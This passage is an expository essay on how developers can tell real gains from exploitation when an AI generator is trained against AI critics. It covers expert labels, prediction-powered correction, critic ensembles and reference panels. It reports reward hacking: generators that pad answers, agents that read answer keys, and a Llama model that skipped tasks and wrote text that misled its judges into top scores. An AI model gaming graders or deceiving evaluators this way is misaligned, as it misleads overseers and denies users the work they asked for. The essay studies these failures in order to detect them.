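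Experts with 45 minutes to read an argument would plausibly do better than the people in Wen and colleagues' study, who had 3 minutes, at finding errors that careful reading can expose, such as a contradiction or an invented quotation. Language models can suggest where to spend that time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. The AI reviewers raised some issues that no human reviewer had. Experts in an audit could similarly check a list of suspected flaws, preferably after a first reading without it, so that the list doesn't steer them away from flaws that models overlook.

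More time won't help readers when the text lacks the deciding evidence. Readers of a research plan have to guess whether it would work. The 73.4% preference for the trained model's likely outcomes in Goel and colleagues' study is a guess of this kind.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how accurate such guesses are. They used research ideas that experts had rated blind in an earlier study, some written by researchers and others by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and the average time spent was 103 hours. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished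 projects.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. This is therefore stronger evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were better. In most cases, scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards.

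Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. They had liked one AI idea partly because it proposed a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped the human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

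Si and colleagues show that blind expert ratings can favour one source of proposals for reasons that experiments don't bear out. A generator trained on such ratings could learn to write proposals that sound ambitious. The study doesn't measure critic exploitation, because Si and colleagues did not train a generator against a critic. It also covers only prompting techniques for language models, and its final scores are still expert opinions, though based on results.

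Executing an idea also costs far more than reviewing it. The average review took 52.5 minutes, while execution took 103 hours. At the study's rate of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, that comes to about $2,660 per idea before computing costs. A developer could execute a small random sample of plans to check how well the experts' ratings predict results. This wouldn't help with a philosophical argument, because there is no experiment to run.

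### Judges who have worked on the same question

An expert who has already spent months on a question is harder to mislead about it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on such experts for the "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce its own paper. An author of the original paper on the same question then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

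The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and the graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One research question was how to detect a change in the data given to a particular kind of model. The agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no useful internal signal existed. The original author called this "a huge leap". A second test on the same question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all of the failures.

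The agents had also revised their papers over many rounds in response to AI reviewers, but optimising against these critics didn't produce convincing bad papers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, although it mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdict. It raised many of the problems the experts found, including concluding too much from a few failed signals, but listed them among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer could tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper. A search of the logs found no significant reward hacking, so the experiment tests the judges' knowledge but not their resistance to a generator that has learned to exploit a critic.

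Kirgis and colleagues argue that peer review is a weaker test of AI research than a shadow evaluation. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. But the graders in a shadow evaluation know that an agent wrote the paper and may prefer their own approach to the question. A developer could reduce this bias by mixing in unlabelled attempts by other human researchers.

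Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. More are hard to find because each test needs an unpublished answer and an author willing to help, and once the paper is public, later agents may look the answer up. If nobody has made progress on a question, no judge has private knowledge of the answer.

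## What can a small set of trusted labels show?

An audit uses only the experts' verdicts, but a developer can combine them with the critic's scores on thousands of outputs that the experts will never read. Experts judge a small random sample of outputs, and the developer measures the average difference between the critic's verdicts and theirs on that sample, then corrects the critic's average over all the outputs by that amount. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for studies that combine a few real measurements with many predictions from a machine learning system. The method assumes nothing about how accurate the predictions are.

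### Correcting the critic's average

If a sound output counts as 1 and an unsound one as 0, and the critic's approvals and rejections count the same way, the estimate is

share of sound outputs = critic's approval rate on all outputs + average of (gold label − critic's verdict) on the labelled outputs.

Each wrong acceptance adds −1 to the sum behind the last term, each wrong rejection adds +1, and each correct verdict adds 0. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this correction term the "rectifier". The rectifier estimates the critic's bias with the sign reversed, which gives a developer the second measurement needed to separate quality from bias.

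Suppose the developer of the research-argument generator checks it after two rounds of training. In each round the critic judges a very large number of arguments, and experts label a fresh random sample of 200.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval rate on all arguments | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong acceptances among the 200 | 16 | 36 |
| Wrong rejections among the 200 | 6 | 6 |
| Correction | (6 − 16)/200 = −5 points | (6 − 36)/200 = −15 points |
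| Estimated share of sound arguments | 60% | 65% |

Approval rose by 15 points, but only 5 of those points seem to reflect better work. That estimate is uncertain because a different sample of 200 arguments would have given slightly different counts. The critic's average has almost no sampling error because it covers so many arguments, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. In round one, the critic and the experts disagreed on 22 of 200 arguments, which gives the differences a variance of 22/200 − 0.05² = 0.1075 and the correction a standard error of √(0.1075/200), or 2.3 percentage points. The standard error is 3.1 points for round two and √(2.3² + 3.1²) ≈ 3.8 points for the change between rounds. The 5-point gain is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 12.5.

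The same labels give stronger evidence about the critic than about the generator. The critic's bias grew by 10 points, which is 2.6 standard errors. The developer can be fairly confident that the critic has come to overrate the generator's work, but still can't tell whether the work improved. The experts would have to label about 930 arguments per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain at the usual significance level.

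The correction works only if the labelled arguments are a random sample of the ones the critic scored. As is usual in an audit, the experts shouldn't see the critic's verdicts, and nobody should use the labels to tune the critic or choose between models.

### How many labels a critic can save

Without the critic, comparing the experts' verdicts in the two rounds would have given a standard error of 4.8 points instead of 3.8. In round one, using the critic makes the 200 labels as informative as about 446 labels alone. In round two, it makes them only as informative as about 243, because the critic makes more mistakes. Exploitation therefore makes the critic less useful for measuring quality when the developer most needs a precise measurement.

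A refinement gives a poor critic less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the version with a tuning weight λ:

estimate = λ × critic's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (gold label − λ × critic's score) on the labelled outputs.

With λ = 1 the estimate is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the critic. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the critic is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.79 in round one, which makes the 200 labels as informative as about 492 labels without the critic. In round two it is about 0.63, and the equivalent is about 276 labels.

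Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far such savings can go. With unlimited critic scores, the best possible method multiplies the value of each gold label by

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the gold labels across the generator's outputs. The critic can predict a share ρ² of the variance in the gold labels, and the experts' labels have to pin down the rest. Scoring more outputs with the critic doesn't change ρ, so it can't remove the need for labels.

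Their main result is that this factor is at most 2 when the critic is no better at judging than the generator is at its task, specifically when the critic agrees with the gold labels at least half of the time but no more often than the generator's outputs are good. The result covers every estimate that is right on average and uses only a yes-or-no critic's verdicts and a random sample of yes-or-no gold labels, without modelling how the verdicts and labels depend on the question.

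Suppose 90 of a generator's 100 outputs are good, and the critic agrees with the gold labels on 90. A critic that approves everything reaches this agreement but provides no information. The most informative critic with the same agreement rejects all 10 bad outputs and 10 good ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, so the developer still needs experts to tell which rejections are correct. For this critic, ρ² is 0.44, and each label counts as 1.8 labels. In general, a critic that makes at least as many mistakes as the generator must wrongly reject at least as many good outputs as it correctly rejects bad ones.

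The critic in the worked example agrees with the experts 89% of the time in round one and 79% in round two, well above the generator's 60% and 65%, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit of 2/ε for a critic that makes ε times as many mistakes as the generator. In round two ε is 0.6 and the limit is 3.3, but the actual factor is 1.4. These limits describe the best case, so they are a poor forecast of what a developer will save.

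In practice the savings were usually smaller still. Dorner and colleagues calculated them for language models judging one another's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 judging chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the critic express uncertainty increased the savings slightly. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used, since it compares the critic's error rate with the generator's.

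High agreement between a critic and the gold labels also doesn't justify skipping the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a critic's verdicts can be uncorrelated with the gold labels at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, and that a critic with 90% agreement can overestimate or underestimate a model's quality by 10 points. If two models differ by a point or two, the critic's raw averages can be trusted to rank them only if agreement exceeds 99% for each model.

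The limit doesn't hold where judging is much easier than doing the work, and many people hope this is true of research. Goel and colleagues gave their critic a rubric for this reason. Only gold labels can show whether a rubric makes judging a plan easier than writing one.

### Why last round's labels go stale

A developer who labels 200 arguments once and reuses the correction saves money but can overestimate how many later arguments are sound. In the example, subtracting round one's 5 points from round two's approval rate gives 75% sound arguments, when the better estimate is 65%. The old labels are still correct, but the arguments they cover no longer represent what the generator writes, because training has made it write more of the arguments that the critic wrongly accepts.

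Putting round one's error rates into the formula from Gupta and Joshi's survey is worse. It gives 80% sound arguments, as if quality had risen by 20 points, because it uses the critic's old rate of accepting bad arguments, 20% (16 of 80), when the critic now accepts 51% (36 of 70). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the critic's error rates into the estimate and offers a version that lets them vary by kind of output. That helps if the developer knows which kinds matter and still has good estimates of the error rates for each, but training may produce a kind that was rare when the experts did the labelling.

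Another shortcut is to correct for a known weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, without collecting new labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps when length is unrelated to quality and hurts when the two are related. In a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, so removing its influence made the critic worse at finding the best ones. In a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the method recovered 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it. Without gold labels, a developer can't tell which case applies. The case may also change as the generator trains, since longer arguments can be better up to a point and padded after it.

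Dorner and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Every training round produces a new model, and a critic's bias can differ greatly between models, so the developer has to estimate the bias again after each round. Fresh labels also require the experts to remain available. *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of language models with expert judgement on executive decisions, notes that extending its results to newer models becomes harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts may have different standards, which can be mistaken for a change in quality. A developer can limit this problem by including some old arguments in each new batch and checking whether their ratings have changed.

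### Gold labels for contested questions

The correction formula assumes the experts' labels are correct. If the experts miss half of the critic's wrong acceptances in both rounds, they report 8 and 18 instead of 16 and 36. The estimates then become 64% and 74%, and the apparent gain doubles from 5 points to 10.

Cooper and colleagues therefore collect ratings of arguments instead of conclusions, as in the Aunt Dahlia example. An expert can judge an objection to utilitarianism without knowing whether the theory is true. An objection about infinite amounts of welfare matters if a statement of the theory claims to cover every case, but it is nearly irrelevant if the statement explicitly covers only finite cases.

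Each entry in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contains a position (a text that makes a claim or argues for one) and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on each of seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the expert rates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the attacked point is to the position |
| Strength | How successfully the critique attacks that point |
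| Correctness | How far the critique's claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
| Single issue | How far it keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good it is as a whole |

Separate criteria make it easier to see why experts disagree, though the criteria can overlap. One expert may rate a critique as strong but peripheral while another rates it as weak but central, because they interpret its conclusion differently. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply strength by centrality and compare the products.

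To measure expert agreement, four experts rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated some of the set. The raters then met for 7 to 8 hours, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Some raters agreed closely on a critique's strength while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true, which supports the idea behind the dataset. Three large disagreements remained, over how to read a text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the position had already taken the objection into account.

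Cooper's own ratings show how much care a gold label needs. On a combined measure of error across the criteria, her first ratings of these critiques differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After she rechecked nearly all of them, before any discussion, the difference fell by more than a third, to 0.077. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 0.169, so the error in her first ratings was closer to the model's than one might expect of a gold standard.

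The raters agreed after 8 hours of discussion, but they were a small group of collaborators who may share intuitions. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The totals imply that at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating. This is understandable because each rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes, even when the texts are short. At 10 minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take more than 350 hours.

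Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a critic's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal critic would score about 85. The best models still score well below that. LMCA makes up 60% of the wider Conceptual Reasoning Index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up the rest. The leading model on that index, Claude Opus 5, scores 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start approaching their ceiling in about a year.

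Under the formula of Dorner and colleagues, these correlations limit how many expert ratings a critic can save. A critic with a correlation of 0.7 would make each expert rating worth about 2 ratings used without the critic, and one at the ceiling of 0.85 would make it worth 3.6. But LMCA contains many critiques that differ plainly in quality. A generator trained against the critic would produce a narrower set of critiques and more that the critic misjudges, so the correlation on that set could be much lower.

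### Training a critic on expert ratings

The same labels can improve a critic. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers asked the model to rate each critique with one digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They then trained the model to put most of that probability near the expert's rating. They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

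The trained critic ranked unseen critiques better in all five. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer training helped further in one follow-up, where the error in ranking pairs of critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve passes through a smaller set of 262 critiques.

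Most of the improvement was in scoring bad critiques. In one test set, 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones had expert ratings of 0.1 or less. The original Qwen model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of these model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

The critic might have achieved this by learning to give low ratings to writing that sounds like a language model's, since Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in their data are disproportionately weak. The researchers therefore tested it on rewritten critiques. The critic kept its advantage over the original model, and its ratings hardly changed between wordings. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. The researchers suspect this was partly because they stopped training too early,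 since longer training in one of the other divisions cut the error on Mandarin from 0.084 to 0.055.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the critic had memorised particular wording, but the critic could still be relying on cues that survive a rewrite, such as the type of objection or the order of a critique's points. The result also doesn't show that the critic would be safe to train a generator against, because nobody wrote the test critiques to exploit this critic. The researchers name that training as the next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. If they are right, training would push the generator towards the arguments that are missing from the 1,461.

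### Why a tuned subset flatters the critic

Those researchers tested their critic on critiques they hadn't used to train it. Without that separation, the agreement figure mostly measures how well the critic fits labels it has already seen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a September report on self-improving agents, gives an example. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the changes that a critic scores higher, which optimises the system without training any weights.

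One of the critics rated code quality from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned the critic's instructions on 15 directories, where it matched the reference scores exactly 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54 directories. If the 54 include those 15, and the critic gave them the same scores both times, it matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

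Tuning probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories, while a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so the critic may have disagreed with that model where it would have agreed with an engineer. With only 15 directories in the first set, 12 matches are also compatible with a true match rate of about 52% to 96%, even before allowing for the tuning.

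Four rounds of rewriting the critic's rubric with stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps did not improve agreement on the full set, which stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the critic write its reasons before its score. He measured all six rounds on the same 54 directories, so picking the best round slightly inflates that figure.

A held-out set protects against this only if it is large enough. On Wahi's largest suite, of 100 contract cases, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is a net two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one. Most of his other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

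The measure of agreement also matters. Average error can look good even when every item gets the same rating, which can't help anyone tell good work from bad. Measures based on ranking or correlation expose this problem. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the code critic's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the critic's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything, yet the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the average human score. In LMCA, Cooper and colleagues similarly found that only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a rater that gave every critique the average mark.

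When a system is optimised against labels, one wrong label can also make the system worse. In a contract-review suite, a software fault had recorded some clauses as compliant although the human reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked required tax clauses, and the agent correctly said so. Because of the wrong label, this answer was scored as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. If the developer had used the label only to estimate an average, the error would have shifted the result by one case.

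### Planting known flaws

Labels take less work to produce if the developer creates the fault. The developer can start with an argument that experts consider sound and remove a necessary step or make a premise false. The critic should then reject the new version. *Beyond Imitation* applies this idea to research papers with inserted errors. Someone still has to check that the original was sound and that the change damages it, but that is quicker than searching an unfamiliar argument for any flaw. Including the unaltered arguments in the test shows whether the critic catches flaws or just rejects many arguments, sound or not.

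Wahi uses planted items for a different purpose, to detect whether a system has seen the answers. His "canary cases" have reference answers that no honest analysis could produce, so a system that passes one has probably seen them. The idea came by accident from a contract case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Agents that could read stored files passed all 47 cases in that suite, including this one, because they had found the answer key. Without file access, the same system passed 68.1%. A canary detects leaked labels well, but it wouldn't reveal a generator that has learned to write persuasive bad arguments.

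Planted flaws measure a critic's error rate on the flaws somebody thought to plant, but training a generator against the critic makes the flaws the critic misses more common. Suppose the critic accepts 10% of arguments with a missing step and 90% of those that misdescribe a source. If one planted flaw in eight is a misdescribed source and the rest are missing steps, the critic accepts 20% of the planted set. If half of the generator's bad arguments later misdescribe a source and the other half are missing a step, the critic accepts 50% of the bad arguments. This is roughly the change between the two rounds of the worked example, and it happens without the critic getting worse at judging either flaw.

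Selection may also explain part of why the original Qwen model overrated bad model-written critiques far more often than bad human-written ones. Cooper and colleagues had chosen some of the model-written critiques because language-model critics rated them highly or disagreed about them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* mentions both this selection and writing style as possible causes, though the selection was weak and not aimed at Qwen. Training against a single critic for hundreds of steps would apply much stronger selection.

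An inserted flaw may also be easier to find because, when someone changes one premise in a sound argument, the remaining text often still fits the original premise, and a careful reader can notice the mismatch. A generator writes the whole argument and can make everything else consistent with the error, as Wen and colleagues' model did when it argued coherently for wrong answers. Developers can make inserted flaws more realistic by taking them from bad outputs that experts found in earlier rounds. They should also report the critic's error rate for each type of flaw. In the example, this would show the critic's weakness on misdescribed sources, which the 20% average hides.

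## Does disagreement among critics reveal exploitation?

Expert labels take time to collect, and a developer needs fresh ones after every round of training. Other language models can score thousands of outputs far more quickly, so a developer can use them as a reference panel, a group of critics that score the generator's outputs for comparison and play no part in training. An output that the training critic approves by mistake should get less approval from critics that make different mistakes, as happened with the second critic in the example of the hundred arguments. Real critics are less independent than that one, and a panel can only reveal errors that its members don't share.

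### Critics that score together during training

Researchers first used groups of critics, called ensembles, to prevent exploitation. Several critics score each output, and the training algorithm uses a combined score, such as the average or the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for the method. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, confirmed the benefit but found that some kinds of exploitation remained because every critic made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their critics came from separate runs of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when the critics differed only in fine-tuning.

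Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show why adding critics stops helping. Suppose each of *n* critics has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two critics have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1/*n* + ρ(*n* − 1)/*n*).

With ρ = 0, this variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With ρ = 0.4, it never falls below 0.4σ², however many critics the developer adds. Selecting the highest-scoring outputs amplifies the remaining error. Suppose a generator produces *K* answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then on average that score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* is the variance. For 100 answers and σ = 1, this bound is 3.0 for a single critic and 1.9 for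 an unlimited number of critics with ρ = 0.4.

In an experiment on 120 school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that choosing answers by the average score of five critics gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using the critics individually. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did reliably better. The generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to stronger generators.

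A developer who trains a generator against an ensemble of critics can't also use those critics as a reference panel, because the generator has learned to satisfy all of them.

### A panel kept out of training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a reference panel in the study that separated misapplied criteria from missing ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended questions, using about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the training critic judged whether an answer met each criterion. In each field, they trained one generator against a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different developers. It used the same rubrics and instructions as the training critics, so any difference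 in verdicts came from the critics themselves.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the verdicts on 300 held-out prompts per field. They looked at criteria that the training critic credited at that checkpoint but had not credited at the one before:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the training critic newly credits three criteria in a research argument. The first, with weight 5, requires the argument to state and answer the strongest objection, and the whole panel rejects it. The second, with weight 3, requires definitions of key terms, and the whole panel accepts it. The third, with weight 2, requires a concrete example, and two of the three panel members reject it. Counting only unanimous rejections, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. A majority rule would make it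 70%, so requiring unanimity gives a cautious estimate as long as the panel is right.

| | Medicine, weak critic | Medicine, strong critic | Science, weak critic | Science, strong critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria the critic credited and the panel's majority rejected, before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
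| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak critics, the proxy score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less. In medicine, the panel's score for the generator's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so much of the early improvement was real, but it then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Medical generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

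The exploitation rate can mislead on its own. Suppose a generator has stopped changing, and the training critic wrongly credits a random 10 of 100 unmet criteria at each checkpoint. About nine of those ten will be new each time, and the panel will reject them all. The exploitation rate is then 100%, although the generator has learned nothing. Some of the rise under the weak critics may also reflect real improvements becoming rarer. But random errors at a fixed rate can't raise the average proxy score, and the weak critics' scores kept rising after the panel's had peaked. The two score curves are therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the rate.

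### What the training critics got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training critic gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the critic accepted part of a requirement as the whole, including the half-met requirements mentioned earlier.
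- In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated. For example, it might accept a recommendation although the criterion also asked for the reason behind it.
- In 29%, it matched too loosely, by accepting a related concept or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both critics, in both fields and throughout training. A better critic seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The panel's members may make them too, so its verdicts should be treated with caution. The sorting could not have revealed such mistakes by the panel, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to explain why the training critic had been fooled, which assumes that the panel was right.

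The researchers also tested the medical generators on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training critic nor a panel member, graded the answers. The generator trained against the weak critic improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The generator trained against the strong critic reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. These results support the panel's assessment of both runs.

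The panel's agreement with human experts gives less reason to treat it as an authority. The researchers compared about 3,200 verdicts per field with those of experts, scoring agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and passes and fails count equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training critic scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 and 80.3, no better than its members alone.

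This suggests that the panel is a reasonable check on GPT-4o-mini but more like a second opinion on GPT-OSS-120B. The panel rejected 15 to 28% of the strong critic's new credits, and some of those rejections were probably mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show how accurate the panel is on answers that training has shaped, because the experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models.

### When every critic uses the same rubric

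Under the strong critic, the training score and the panel's score rose together, so those scores alone would suggest that training had worked. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel's models compare answers from the original and trained medical generators on 500 prompts. The models preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4% when they judged quality without it.

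| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of the difference. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while their score on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

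This could happen because listing ten things a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. A generator that adds twenty claims to an answer gains credit for those on the list and loses little for those that are false. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones, tended to score higher on the criteria that reward content. They treat this as a correlation because they did not retrain the generator with a different balance of criteria.

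HealthBench did not reveal the problem either, because it also scores answers with rubrics. Its rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content. On its questions, verdicts with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original prompts. Balance may explain part of the higher agreement, but something else must have differed too, because the overall rating without a rubric also fell less on the HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics did not influence the generator's training or these ratings, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall.

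The instructions for the judgement without a rubric told the models to count false claims, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That priority is sensible in medicine, but it favours the original generator's short answers, and no medical experts compared the same pairs. The 78.4% is therefore better evidence that the rubric had left out something important than of how much worse the answers had become. A developer can still easily copy the experiment by asking the same panel for verdicts with and without the rubric, and can then have experts read the outputs where the verdicts differ.

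### Exploitation that transfers to other critics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where both a gold critic and a benchmark's critic rated exploitative answers highly. Their design follows that of Gao and colleagues. The gold critic was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud's team used as its strong training critic. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores from about 164,000 examples, then used the Qwen models as critics to train three small generators.

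Generators trained against critics that gave a score directly followed the familiar pattern, in which the proxy score climbed towards 9 while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger critics only delayed the fall. Other critics first learned to imitate the gold critic's reasoning, then wrote out their reasoning before scoring. With reasoning critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising too, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the gold scores showed no sign of exploitation.

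Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one of these generators, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the critic about what the user was entitled to and how good the output was. One prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The output contained no essay, and the gold critic gave it 9. The critic's instructions already warned against outputs designed to win high scores. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this trick, but the gold critic still didn't detect it.

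The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A second Llama generator, trained against a reasoning critic that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks and did even better.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained against a critic that compared pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
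| Llama 8B, trained against a critic that scored single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, used different instructions and judged different prompts. A developer who treated it as an independent check would have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model had become one of the best creative writers available.

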